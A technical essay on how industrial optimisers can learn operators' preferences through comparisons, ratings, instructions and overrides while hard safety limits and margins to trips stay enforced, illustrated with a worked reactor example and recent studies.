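# Adapting industrial optimisers to operator preferences under hard safety limits

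## Plants, operators and the limits an optimiser must respect

An industrial optimiser is software that chooses or recommends the settings of a plant, such as the temperature of a reactor or the number of chillers running in a cooling system, to raise output, save energy or meet some other goal. It works alongside operators, the people who supervise the plant from a control room and can change its settings themselves. Two competent operators may run the same plant differently. One may stay well away from every limit and dislike frequent changes, while another runs closer to the limits to make more product. Operators often switch off an optimiser that ignores such differences. But an optimiser that adapted to operators' preferences without restriction could run the plant too close to a shutdown or an accident. Engineers therefore need to work out how software can learn the way a particular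 operator likes a plant to run, and how to make sure that nothing it learns takes the plant past a safety limit.

### The layers of plant control

The first large continuous plants had one operator for each valve, which soon became impractical. Modern plants divide the work among layers that run at different speeds. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) describes three of these layers, connected by setpoints, which are the target values that lower-level controllers are meant to hold.

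The regulatory layer sits at the bottom of the control hierarchy and acts within seconds to stop the process from drifting. A typical controller compares a measured temperature with its setpoint and opens or closes a coolant valve to reduce the difference, called the error. Most are PID controllers, whose output depends on the present error, the error accumulated over time and how fast the error is changing.

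Above them, on a scale of minutes, the supervisory layer adjusts the setpoints of many such loops together. Some plants do this with combinations of PID controllers and simple switching logic. Others use model predictive control (MPC), which repeats one cycle indefinitely. The controller reads the latest measurements, uses a model to predict how the plant would respond to various series of future moves, and picks the series with the lowest cost that stays within the limits. It carries out only the first move, then starts again with fresh measurements. Skogestad gives the typical cost as

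J = Σ [ (y_k − y_s,k)ᵀ Q (y_k − y_s,k) + Δu_kᵀ R Δu_k ],

with the sum running over the steps k of the prediction. Here y_k is the predicted value of the controlled variables, y_s,k their setpoints and Δu_k the change in the controls at step k. The matrix Q sets how much a deviation from the setpoint costs, and R sets how much a change in the controls costs. A large R gives a calm plant that returns to target slowly, and a small R gives the opposite. No law of physics fixes the ratio between the two, so there is room here for an operator's taste.

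MPC normally sends setpoints to the PID controllers, which control the valves. According to ABB's *Model predictive control technology demystified*, an MPC program on a separate server must also track which PID controllers will currently accept its setpoints, and it often sends a regular "heartbeat" signal so that the control system can check that the program is still running.

The optimisation layer is the slowest, working on a scale of about an hour. It looks for the setpoints that minimise economic cost, which is the cost of feed and energy minus the value of the product. Skogestad notes that industrial plants usually lack this layer, although textbook diagrams always show it. In these plants, people do the economic optimisation by hand or engineers build it into the control layer below. In an August 2026 talk, *PID is the future of Advanced Control*, Skogestad (2026) described MPC as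 still mostly a tool of large refineries and petrochemical plants. "Optimiser" therefore refers to a role, which can be filled by an hourly economic program, an MPC controller with economic terms in its objective, or a learned controller that issues setpoints.

Control layers work well together only if each is clearly faster than the one above it. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that each should be at least 4 times faster, and preferably 10. The lower figure is based on the response of a simple control loop, which covers 63% of the distance to a new setpoint after one time constant and 98% after four. If the upper layer issues new setpoints much sooner than that, typically when the factor is 3 or less, the two layers start to counteract each other and the plant oscillates. An operator who complains that an optimiser keeps changing setpoints may therefore be expressing a preference or may have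 noticed a design fault.

### Advising and acting

Some optimisers only recommend setpoints, and the operator decides whether to enter them. Others write setpoints into the control system themselves, and the operator steps in when something looks wrong. Both kinds can use the same calculation, but a bad setpoint from the second kind takes effect unless somebody or something stops it, rather than only if an operator enters it.

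Engineers who let software control equipment usually restrict what it can do. The learning controller in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) can only turn each piece of heating or cooling equipment off, or run it at one of two fixed temperature setpoints, and it chooses every 180 seconds. These coarse choices made the real installation more stable but gave up some of the possible savings.

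Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, applied the same idea more ambitiously, to a language model supervising a simulated chemical plant during disturbances. The model could move nine setpoints within bounds, switch on control loops that engineers had prepared, start one of four audited procedures, order a shutdown or do nothing, but it had no access to the valves. A separate program simulated most proposals six hours ahead. It rejected, for instance, a change that would bring the reactor within 3 °C of its automatic shutdown temperature if doing nothing would keep it at least 1 °C further away. After a rejection, the model could revise its proposal once. If that failed, the plant carried on as before.

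### From the chosen range to the trip

A useful optimiser will push a plant towards its limits, because operating there is usually most profitable. The plant in Alhazmi's simulation is the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem. In *Self-Optimizing Control of a Large-Scale Plant*, Larsson, Hestetun and colleagues describe its cheapest steady operation, in which five variables are exactly at a limit, including reactor pressure (maximum), reactor liquid level (minimum) and agitator speed (maximum). A plant variable typically has several limits, so it matters a good deal which one the optimiser uses.

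The table lists them in the order a rising temperature would reach them. Its last column refers to a simple reactor, the example used from here on.

| Level | Who sets it | What happens there | Example reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen range | The operator | The optimiser keeps the plant inside the range | Around 130 °C or 137 °C |
| Operating limit | Plant engineers | Normal operation ends; the optimiser may not go further | 140 °C |
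| Alarm | Plant engineers | The operator has to respond | Between 140 °C and 150 °C |
| Trip | Safety engineers | The protection system shuts the reactor down | 150 °C |

Mechanical devices such as relief valves come after the trip, followed by the design limit of the equipment. The gap between the trip and the design limit has to allow for time as well as temperature, because sensors, logic and valves take time to respond. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) defines the time available to them as the interval between reaching the trip setting and reaching the design limit. If the plant can heat up to the design limit before the shutdown valve closes, the trip setting is too high, even if it is many degrees below the limit.

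Companies do not label these levels consistently. *Don't Let Your Safe Operating Limits Leave You S.O.L*, by the safety consultancy exida, reports a survey that asked which single piece of information matters most for establishing safe operating limits. 51% of respondents named trip and relief settings or normal operating limits, rather than equipment properties such as design constraints. A post on the Louisiana Law Blog describes a related confusion, in which an operator who never means to run a vessel above 175 psi records 180 psi as its safe limit, although the equipment can take much more. The operator believes this is extra safe, and in a sense it is, but it records a choice as a property of the vessel. An optimiser that takes its limits from such records cannot tell which of them it may adapt to the person on shift. Recording a real safety limit as an operator's habit would be far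 worse.

### Protection layers and how often they fail

The protection system, also called a safety instrumented system, is separate equipment with its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves. *Control systems*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes two functions of such a system. A trip detects that the plant has gone beyond a set point and brings it to a safe state. An interlock blocks actions by an operator or a control program that could start a hazard. HSE expects the protection system to be independent enough of the control system that no single fault disables both.

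Engineers describe the reliability of such a layer by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. Safety integrity levels (SILs) group these probabilities into bands. A protective function at SIL 1 fails on between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands, and each further level, up to SIL 4, is ten times more reliable. Operators also count as a layer, though a weak one. HSE's typical figure for an operator failing to take the correct action is 1 in 10, and exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to 1 in 100.

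If the layers are independent, their failure probabilities multiply. Suppose a fault in the ordinary controls, including the optimiser, sends the reactor towards dangerous temperatures once in ten years. The operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and the trip fails one time in a hundred. The accident then happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. This calculation is no longer valid if the layers share a component, because one faulty temperature sensor that feeds the optimiser, the alarm and the trip could defeat all of them at once.

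An optimiser therefore counts for little as a safety device. HSE accepts no claimed failure rate better than 1 in 100,000 per hour, or roughly one failure in eleven years, for a control system that has not been designed and assessed as safety-related. An optimiser can also make the plant less safe without touching any protective equipment. If it runs the reactor so close to the limit that dangerous excursions happen once a year instead of once in ten years, the accident in the example becomes ten times as frequent. HSE accordingly asks designers to consider how failures of ordinary controls increase the number of demands on the protection system. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2018) ranks effective process control as the most important protection layer, because a plant that stays within its normal boundaries produces few incidents.

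For the same reason, an optimiser should not use the trip point as its own boundary. Industry guidance that exida cites counts every excursion beyond a safe operating limit as a challenge to the safety systems and an early warning, even when the protection works.

### What an operator may choose

A hard limit is a bound on a plant variable that must hold at every moment, not only on average. A safety margin is the required distance between where the plant may run and where harm or an automatic shutdown (a trip) begins. For the example reactor, the hard limit on the optimiser is 140 °C and the margin to the trip is 10 °C. A preference is an operator's ranking of ways of running the plant within the hard limits. A wish to run the reactor at 143 °C, however strong, is not a preference in this sense because it would exceed the hard limit.

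Control engineers also use "hard" in a narrower sense. The solver in an MPC program may never plan to cross a hard limit, but it may plan to cross a soft one at a penalty. Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024), in *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, studied such a program at a refinery, where it handles 47 variables on a distillation column. Its configuration has no hard upper limits on the controlled variables, which are outcomes, such as temperatures, that the program can influence but not set directly. This is because after a large disturbance there may be no series of moves that keeps every outcome within bounds, and a solver with only hard limits would then return no answer. The choice is sensible for a controller, but it means that entering 140 °C as a limit in an MPC program does not by itself make 140 °C a hard limit in the sense used here.

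Many choices remain within the hard limits. The most obvious is how to weight the goals, since operators disagree about how much extra energy use or variation in quality to accept for more output. Another is the size and frequency of moves, which the matrix R governs in MPC and a minimum waiting time between setpoint changes can govern elsewhere. An operator may also favour one of several pumps, chillers or boilers that could do the same job, perhaps because another is noisy or due for repair.

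The remaining item is extra distance from a limit. Control engineers already keep some distance, called the backoff, to allow for disturbances and model errors, but an operator may want more. Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* describes MPC as removing the operator's "safety cushion", the slack that some control systems leave because they cannot hold the plant steady. Owners like this because the slack costs money. Skogestad puts the loss at λ × B, where B is the backoff in the units of the variable and λ is the shadow price of the limit, the gain from moving it by one unit. If one more degree would earn $20 an hour, an operator who keeps 3 °C of extra distance costs the plant about $60 an hour. The operator should be shown this cost, but it does not make the preference illegitimate.

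Preferences about distance work in one direction only. An operator may widen a margin but may not narrow it below the required minimum. In the example, the optimiser's upper bound on temperature is

upper bound = min(140 °C, the operator's own bound).

When the required limit is 140 °C, an operator who asks for a limit of 135 °C gets it, but one who asks for 145 °C gets 140 °C. Any temperature below 135 °C is also below 140 °C, so a controller that respects the tighter limit also respects the required one, and a mistake in learning the operator's preference costs money but does not make the plant less safe. A controller held only to 145 °C could exceed the required limit. Engineers decide whether to raise that limit, under procedures partly set by law.

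The refinery that Vargan and colleagues studied shows why software has to enforce the rule. Operators there can temporarily replace the limits in the controller's technical documentation with their own. They usually tighten them, to calm part of the process during a disturbance, but they sometimes relax them. A documented limit may protect people or only product quality. Relaxing it can be reasonable in the second case, so the software has to distinguish between the two kinds.

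A wider margin on one limit, however, is harmless only if the plant can still satisfy all its other limits at the same time. Plant variables depend on each other, so moving further from one limit can bring the plant too close to another. In one such failure in Alhazmi's simulations, several moves in succession destabilised the liquid level in a vessel downstream of the reactor, even though the screening program checked each move separately.

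### The example reactor

In a learning controller, the state is the information about the plant on which the controller bases its choice, and an action is what it does next. The reward is a number that scores each step, and the policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Learning means finding the policy that collects the most reward over time, not just in the next step. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these terms with a small reactor whose state is a temperature and a concentration. Choosing "high coolant flow" moves the reactor from medium to low temperature with a probability of 90%, and disturbances keep it at medium in the remaining 10% of cases. The paper uses costs instead of rewards, which only reverses the sign.

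The reactor used here is simpler still. Its temperature T follows

T(next) = T + 0.5u + w.

The control u lies between −10 (full cooling) and 10 (full heating), so one step can change the temperature by up to 5 °C. The disturbance w is at most 1 °C in either direction. The example assumes that this bound always holds and that the thermometer is exact, though neither is guaranteed in a real plant. The operating limit is 140 °C and the trip is at 150 °C. If the optimiser failed with the heating fully on, the temperature could rise by 6 °C per step, and a reactor that started at 140 °C could cross the 10 °C margin and reach the trip in two steps.

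Operator A likes to run at 130 °C with small moves, meaning that u changes little from one step to the next. Operator B likes 137 °C, because a hotter reactor produces more. A reward that can express both tastes is

reward = −(T − T*)² − c(Δu)²,

where T* is the preferred temperature, Δu is the change in the control since the previous step and c is the weight on calm operation. Operator A has T* = 130 and a large c, and operator B has T* = 137 and a small c. The state consists of the temperature and the previous value of u.

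A simple policy for either operator is u = 2k(T* − T), which corrects a fraction k of the error at each step. Once the reactor is near its target, each new error is (1 − k) times the previous error plus w. If the worst disturbance keeps repeating, the error grows towards 1/k degrees. Between consecutive steps, u changes by at most 4k. With k = 1, the temperature stays within 1 °C of the target, but u can change by 4 in one step. With k = 1/4, u never changes by more than 1 per step, but the temperature can be almost 4 °C off target.

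The gentle policy suits operator A and keeps the reactor between 126 and 134 °C. The brisk one suits operator B and keeps it between 136 and 138 °C. Suppose the optimiser learns B's target from one set of observations and A's gentle pace from another, and combines them. If the reactor starts at its 137 °C target with k = 1/4, five bad disturbances in a row take it to 140.05 °C, just over the limit. The target may be no higher than 140 − 1/k, so a gentler policy needs a larger backoff. Process engineers use the same relation when they "squeeze and shift", first reducing the variation and then moving the setpoint closer to the limit. Because combining parts of two safe policies can produce an unsafe one, the optimiser has to check the complete policy against 140 °C each time it changes any part of it.

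## Learning preferences from comparisons, ratings and instructions

In the reward for the example reactor, the preferred temperature T* and the weight c on calm operation depend on the operator. If an engineer asked for these values, most operators could name a temperature, but few could say whether c should be 0.1 or 10, because c isn't displayed on any screen. Operators instead see whether the reactor runs calmly or keeps fluctuating.

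Larger controllers have many such weights. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the parameters of an MPC objective often have no immediate relation to how the plant behaves under it. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) adds that people struggle to interpret even the weights they chose themselves, because a weight's effect depends on the units and scale of each goal.

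Comparing two runs is easier, because the operator only has to look at two sets of trend curves and pick the better one, without explaining why. Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2020) used such comparisons in *Preference-based MPC calibration* to tune the controller of a simulated self-driving car. After several attempts they had not found a formula that scored its driving properly, but one of them could judge which of two drives was better.

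Ratings, such as scores out of ten, show how much better one run was than another as well as which was better. But one operator's 7 may be another's 5, and the same operator's scale can drift over months. A cautious approach is to keep only the order of the ratings, so that an 8 and a 5 from the same operator in the same session count as one comparison.

El Hasnaouy and colleagues explain that comparisons are fair only if both runs start from the same state. Operator B would prefer a run that began at 137 °C to one that began at 125 °C, whichever controller was better. A real plant seldom starts twice from the same state, so operators will often have to compare simulated runs.

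### From answers to utilities

Suppose that each run has a utility U, a number that is higher the more the operator likes the run. Real operators do not always pick the run with the higher utility, and they waver most when two runs are almost equally good. The Bradley-Terry model captures this by giving each run a positive strength s and assuming that the operator picks run 1 over run 2 with probability s₁/(s₁ + s₂). Writing s = exp(U), which is always positive, and dividing top and bottom by exp(U₁) gives

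P(1 over 2) = exp(U₁) / (exp(U₁) + exp(U₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U₁ − U₂))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the utilities. If the difference is 1.1, then exp(−1.1) is about 0.333 and the probability is 1/1.333, or about 75%. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (2019) uses a similar, older model, which Thurstone proposed in 1927. Thurstone's model also makes errors more likely when utilities are close, but it uses a curve based on the normal distribution.

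Software fits the model by finding the parameters that make the operator's recorded answers most probable. Adding the same constant to every utility changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot show whether an operator is happy with any of the runs. Doubling every utility moves the predicted probabilities closer to 0 or 1. The overall size of the fitted weights therefore reflects how consistently the operator answers, and their ratios reflect the operator's priorities.

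### What A and B reveal about the reactor

If two steady runs of the reactor have equally large control moves, the reward −(T − T*)² − c(Δu)² is higher for the run whose temperature is closer to the preferred temperature T*. A choice between runs at 130 °C and 134 °C therefore shows whether T* is above or below 132 °C.

The weight c needs a different question, such as a choice between the gentle policy (k = 1/4) and the brisk one (k = 1). If disturbances are spread evenly between −1 and 1 °C, the gentle policy has an average squared temperature error of 0.76 and an average squared move of 0.10. The brisk policy has 0.33 and 2.67. The gentle run earns the higher reward if

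0.76 + 0.10c < 0.33 + 2.67c,

which means that c is greater than about 1/6. Both operators can judge this pair at a target of 133 °C, where even the gentle policy stays below 137 °C. The distance between 133 °C and T* is the same in both runs and cancels out.

| Choice | A picks | So for A | B picks | So for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 or 130 °C | 130 °C | T* > 128 | 130 °C | T* > 128 |
| 130 or 134 °C | 130 °C | T* < 132 | 134 °C | T* > 132 |
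| 135 or 137 °C | 135 °C | T* < 136 | 137 °C | T* > 136 |
| 137 or 139 °C | 137 °C | T* < 138 | 137 °C | T* < 138 |
| Gentle or brisk | Gentle | c > 1/6 | Brisk | c < 1/6 |

After five questions, A's preferred temperature must lie between 128 and 132 °C and B's between 136 and 138 °C, and their weights on calm operation fall on opposite sides of 1/6.

The table treats every answer as certain. The Bradley-Terry model replaces these sharp bounds with probabilities. Suppose A's true preference is 130 °C and A picks 130 over 134 °C three times out of four. The reward difference of 16 then corresponds to a utility difference of 1.1. Between 130 and 131 °C, the reward difference is only 1, so the utility difference is about 0.07. A would pick 130 °C 52% of the time, so asking A to compare these two temperatures would reveal little about the preference.

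If B had picked 139 over 137 °C, the answers would have set no upper bound on T*. The optimiser would still keep its target at or below 140 − 1/k, because the answers determine only the reward. Some researchers also try to learn limits from preferences, but here engineers set the 140 °C limit.

### Tuning a controller with GLISp

The reactor's reward has a known form with two unknown numbers. Often nobody knows the form either. Bemporad and Piga introduced GLISp for this case in *Active preference learning based on radial basis functions* (2019). It searches for good controller settings using nothing but a person's preferences. As Zhu and colleagues applied it, the procedure runs as follows:

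1. **Propose settings.** An engineer decides which settings may vary and within what ranges. The software starts with ten random combinations spread across those ranges.
2. **Run the controller** with a proposed combination.
3. **Ask for a comparison.** The person says whether the new run is better than the best one so far, worse, or about as good.
4. **Fit a surrogate**, which is a formula Ĵ(θ) that estimates how bad any combination of settings θ would look to this person. It is a weighted sum of smooth functions, each centred on a combination already tried. The software picks the weights so that the preferred run of each pair has a lower Ĵ by at least a small margin.
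5. **Choose the next settings** by minimising Ĵ(θ)/ΔĴ − δz(θ), then return to step 2.

In the last formula, ΔĴ is the range of Ĵ over the combinations tried so far. The function z is zero at those combinations and positive everywhere else, so it rewards exploration. With δ = 0 the search relies entirely on the surrogate and may miss the best settings, while a very large δ makes the search ignore the person's answers. Zhu and colleagues used δ = 0.3.

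They tested the method on two simulated systems, with 50 experiments and 49 comparisons in each, and Zhu judged every comparison. The first was a chemical reactor that had to move from a reactant concentration of 8.56 to 2 kmol/m³ within two days. GLISp tuned the controller's time step, how far ahead it predicts and its weight on changes in coolant temperature. The result was about as good as that of an automatic search that also used 50 experiments to minimise a scoring formula. But the researchers had needed several rounds of trial and error to write that formula, which are not counted in the 50 experiments.

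The second system was the self-driving car, which had to keep its lane and overtake a slower vehicle. GLISp tuned five settings and found a controller that Zhu judged satisfactory. The controller's slowest calculation took 0.0808 seconds, just within the chosen time step of 0.085 seconds.

These results are encouraging, but the test was small. One of the researchers was the only judge, and the car had no alternative tuning to compare with. On a real reactor, 50 runs of up to two days each could take 100 days. Some combinations can also make the controlled system unstable, and Zhu and colleagues suggest interrupting such a run and asking for a preference anyway. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a real plant needs a method that handles unknown limits during the search, such as *C-GLISp* (2021). Among other variants, *GLISp-r* (2022) adds convergence guarantees, and *Regularized GLISp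 for sensor-guided human-in-the-loop optimization* (2025) combines preferences with sensor measurements.

The choice of settings in step 1 also affects safety. In both tests, the controller could exceed its output limits but incurred a penalty for doing so, and Zhu and colleagues include that penalty among the tunable parameters. On a plant, it should be left out of the tuning, because an operator who kept choosing the more productive run could gradually reduce the penalty for crossing a limit.

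### Learning the objective itself

In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) learn the objective of an MPC program directly by using the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a cost function to human preferences between pairs of runs. The controller then minimises that cost. The limits remain separate constraints, so whatever cost is learned, the controller may only plan moves that its model predicts will stay within them. This protects the plant only as far as the model is accurate. They also note that an arbitrary learned cost does not guarantee a stable plant.

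The test system was a simulation of three masses joined by springs, and a hidden formula supplied the "human" answers. With 20 comparisons, the learned cost correctly predicted 92% of new answers, but the resulting controller performed 36% worse, by the hidden formula, than one that used the formula itself. With 1,000 comparisons, the learned cost predicted 99.8% of new answers and the controller performed 1.3% worse. Progress in between was uneven, and the controller learned from 100 comparisons did worse than the one learned from 60.

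The method did less well when the operator preferred whichever run settled fastest, a preference the learned cost could not represent exactly. Its accuracy in predicting new answers levelled off at about 94%. Predicting an operator's choices accurately also did not guarantee good control. After 20 comparisons, accuracy was 91%, but the controller using the learned cost typically took 16 steps to settle, compared with 10 for controllers with random weights.

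Choosing comparisons carefully reduces the number an operator must make. El Hasnaouy and colleagues chose pairs for which the current model's predictions were uncertain and that differed from each other and from earlier pairs. The second condition is necessary because predictions are always uncertain for two nearly identical runs, and comparing them provides little information. With 40 comparisons in total, their controller matched one trained on 300, and the simulated judge preferred it from 101 of 200 starting states. An operator could realistically be asked for 40 comparisons, but probably not 300.

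### Fine-tuning a bioreactor controller

Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026), in *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*, used feedback from a human expert. Their plant is a simulated batch reactor in which microorganisms produce penicillin. The biomass concentration must not exceed 3.7 mol/L, so that the organisms get enough oxygen. They deliberately started with a mediocre controller, an approximate MPC, which is a neural network that imitates a full MPC program and responds much faster.

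A process expert compared pairs of ten-minute segments drawn from a set of 350. Gerold and colleagues then wrote automatic rules based on patterns in the expert's choices. One rule rejects a segment that crosses the biomass limit if the other segment does not. Another rejects segments with enough substrate, the organisms' food, to inhibit growth. The expert judged the remaining pairs, which often involved a choice between more penicillin now and more biomass to produce it later. Together, the expert and the rules produced 2,133 preferences.

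Three neural networks learned a reward for each minute of operation from these preferences, using the Bradley-Terry formula to compare the total rewards of the two segments. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the controller to increase the average of the three networks' rewards. For each type of reward, Gerold and colleagues trained 25 controllers and tested the best three from 100 starting conditions, for 150 one-minute steps each. The table shows the highest-scoring of the three. The score includes penicillin and smooth feeding but no penalty for violations.

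| Controller | Average score | Violations of the biomass limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full MPC | 116.2 | 0 |
| Approximate MPC before fine-tuning | 96.4 | 3 |
| Preferences, 10-minute segments | 106.8 | 0 |
| Preferences, 5-minute segments | 101.7 | 0 |
| Preferences, 20-minute segments | 111.5 | 283 |
| Preferences, mixed segments | 108.4 | 0 |
| Written reward | 108.9 | 0 |
| Written reward plus preferences | 110.1 | 0 |
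| Direct preference method | 112.2 | 1,857 |

The scores of a single controller varied by about 20 between starting conditions, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. The effect of segment length is clearer. A preference applies to a whole segment, so if a 20-minute segment crosses the limit in its last minute, the answer does not identify that minute as the cause. Five-minute segments located the limit better but were too short to show that extra biomass helps later. Mixing segment lengths gave both advantages, and the three best controllers trained this way all scored about 108 without a violation.

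The direct method adjusts the controller without using a reward, until its actions resemble those in the preferred segments more closely than those in the rejected ones. The resulting controller scored highest among the fine-tuned controllers because it settled at a biomass concentration slightly above the limit. It exceeded the limit in about 12% of the 15,000 simulated steps, which is a failure if the limit is hard, even though the excess averaged only 0.016 mol/L, less than half a percent of the limit.

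The zeros in the table are a real improvement in measured safety, but they don't guarantee that the controllers will never cross the limit. Even if the 100 starting conditions were a fair sample, 100 runs without a violation would be consistent with a violation rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. Gerold and colleagues also picked the best of 25 controllers, and a real bioreactor will differ from the simulated one. More fundamentally, nothing in these controllers blocks a feed rate that would take the biomass over the limit. The learned reward only discourages crossing it, and enough extra penicillin could outweigh that.

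### One model per operator or one for everybody

A separate model for each operator preserves their differences, but a new operator starts with no data. A pooled model, fitted to all operators' answers, has more data but may suit none of them. If operator A always picks 130 °C over 137 °C and operator B always picks 137 °C, the pooled model gives each choice a probability of 50%, as if both operators were indifferent. It may then settle on 133.5 °C, which neither operator wants.

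*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that, when users differ, one user's data may not help in learning another's preferences. Sharing data works if their preferences have something in common. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) assumes that everyone chooses based on the same few factors, such as price and quality, but weighs them differently.

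*Preference Completion* (2015) calculates how many questions each user has to answer when users are modelled together. With d₁ users, d₂ items and r shared factors, the number is about r(1 + d₂/d₁), compared with about r·d₂ when each user is modelled alone. For 20 operators, 100 possible runs and two shared factors, that is 12 questions instead of 200. Both formulas leave out logarithmic factors, which make the numbers larger in practice.

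A hierarchical model estimates each operator's preferences from both their own answers and the rest of the crew's. It assumes that individual preferences follow a crew-wide distribution, and it estimates both together. Suppose the crew's preferred temperatures average 133 °C, with a standard deviation of 3 °C. The estimate for a new operator who has answered no questions is 133 °C. If the first few answers point to 137 °C with an uncertainty of 3 °C, the crew average and the answers count equally, and the estimate is 135 °C. If further answers still point to 137 °C but reduce the uncertainty to 1 °C, the answers count nine times as much as the crew average, and the estimate rises to 136.6 °C.

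This is probably the best default for a control room, where a few people each answer a few dozen questions. It works less well if the crew has two camps, since the average then matches neither camp's preferences. *A Topic Modeling Approach to Ranking* (2014) handles such populations by treating each person as a mixture of several shared rankings.

### Inconsistent answers and shift changes

Some inconsistency is normal. If an operator prefers one run to another 75% of the time, two independent answers to the same question agree only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, so one contradiction is no reason to discard what the optimiser has learned. GLISp allows the surrogate to violate a stated preference at a penalty. A Bayesian method such as *Preference Construction* (2025) keeps a probability for every candidate model, so one mistaken answer cannot rule out the right one.

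Inconsistent answers can also mean that something has changed. An operator may want a steadier reactor during a feed change than on a quiet night, in which case the model should include the situation. Preferences also drift, so recent answers deserve more weight. In experiments, air traffic controllers even rejected some of their own past solutions when these were presented as automated advice. Repeating a few questions at intervals helps to distinguish a change of mind from ordinary noise.

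At a shift change, the optimiser has to replace one operator's preferences with another's while the plant keeps running. In the example reactor, the gentle policy allows a target of at most 136 °C, so B's target of 137 °C is safe only with the brisk policy. The optimiser should therefore change the pace before the target when B takes over from A, and lower the target first when A takes over from B. Better still, it could store each operator's settings as a complete, checked policy and switch everything at once. If it does not know who is on shift, the crew's average preferences are a reasonable start, once checked against the limits.

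Engineers can also prepare several policies in advance for operators to switch between. *MORL4PC* (Kotecha, Bloor and colleagues, 2025) produced a set of neural-network policies for a simulated reactor, each balancing setpoint error and cost differently. When deposits in the reactor reduced heat transfer, switching policies kept it much closer to its setpoint than staying with one policy, at a similar cost. The reward only penalises emergency shutdowns, so none of these policies has a built-in hard limit.

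### Preferences in words

Operators already discuss preferences in words, as when one asks another to "take it easy on the reactor tonight". *ChatMPC* (2023) describes a fast loop that controls the plant and a slower loop around it that turns such remarks from the user into new controller parameters. Recent systems use a large language model for this translation.

*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) describes a system that turns a user's instructions into controller weights for a simulated car. A language model rates each driving goal from 1 to 10, and the software scales these ratings into the weights. The user reads a plain-language summary and confirms or corrects it before any change takes effect. "We are very late, please be quick" produced a speed weight of 9 and an acceleration penalty of 2. "I'm feeling dizzy"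 raised the penalties on acceleration and fast steering to 7, compared with 5 for a later request to drive normally.

The weights moved in the right direction, but the driving did not always change to match. For the dizzy passenger, the car accelerated slightly harder than after the request to drive normally (0.25 against 0.22 m/s²) and steered slightly more sharply (0.67 against 0.62 radians per second). A summary describes the intended change, so a user who approves it may still get different behaviour. It would be safer to show operators simulated runs with the old and new weights side by side and ask which they prefer. Where simulation is slow, a trained predictor like the one in *Learning to Probe LLM-Generated Controllers Online with Conformally Regularized Data Sampling* (2026) can estimate how well the proposed weights will perform before a full run.

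A more serious failure came from a false description of the situation, in which the car had already joined its lane and faced no immediate risk of collision. The language model gave less weight to risk, and the car collided with another vehicle in the simulation. The controller's very large penalty on likely collisions, which the language model could not change, did not prevent the crash.

Several designs restrict what the language model can alter. Ceyhan's ParetoChat translates requests into weights, priorities or target values for a separate optimisation program, but cannot rewrite the problem or add constraints. In tests with an artificial decision maker, it needed to evaluate fewer solutions than established interactive methods, but its results were less consistent in quality. Ceyhan also found translation errors in a food delivery application, and recommends showing users the chosen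 parameters so they can correct them.

The robot controller in *Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots* (2026) accepts changes only to a fixed list of parameters and stops the robot's motors while it updates them. A reactor cannot pause like this, so its controller must keep using the old weights until the new ones have passed every check. The robot's list also includes speed bounds. A plant's list could include bounds that an operator sets tighter than the hard limits, but not the hard limits themselves.

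Weights may also be too simple to capture what the operator wants. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn people's descriptions of their priorities into weights for choosing flights, headphones and exam timetables. This worked very well when a weighted sum could reproduce the person's ranking, but otherwise it could do worse than simpler methods. Operator B, for example, prefers 137 °C to both 135 °C and 139 °C, but a single positive weight on temperature would push the reactor to its limit.

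*Numbers Beat Words* (2026) found that a textbook numerical method tuned a simple temperature-type control loop on a stirred-tank reactor better than a language model did. The numerical method had an accumulated error of 0.106, close to the best possible 0.102, compared with 0.162 for the language model. This suggests using a language model to interpret the operator's request and a numerical method to find the settings.

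The optimiser needs to check even a perfectly translated instruction against the safety limits. If operator B asks for calmer control and the optimiser replaces the brisk policy with the gentle one, it also has to lower B's target to 136 °C to stay within them, and it should tell B why.

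## What clamped limits, rejected advice and overrides reveal

Operators have time to answer only a few comparison questions. But they also react to an optimiser without being asked, by rejecting a recommended setpoint, overriding an action with their own, or clamping a variable, which means narrowing the range in which the optimiser may move it. The control system can log these reactions without taking any of the operators' time. They are harder to interpret than answers, because an operator may step in for reasons unrelated to preference.

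### Clamping, dropping and switching off

In *Switching off*, process control consultant Boder describes a refinery whose optimiser had been off for a long time. The optimiser coordinated the controllers of a catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, and of the distillation columns behind it. Over time, the operators had clamped most of the flows, temperatures and pressures that the controllers could move, and many of the outcomes that the controllers had to keep within bounds. This left the optimiser with nothing to optimise. Boder calls clamping the most common problem he has seen with such controllers.

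Each clamp may have been sensible when the operator set it. In *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues explain that operators often tighten a limit because of an instrument problem or a temporary condition in the plant. Normal conditions may take days or weeks to return, and by then people may forget to lift the clamp. The cracker controller at the Burnaby Refinery in Canada has more than 100 variables, so a forgotten clamp is easy to miss.

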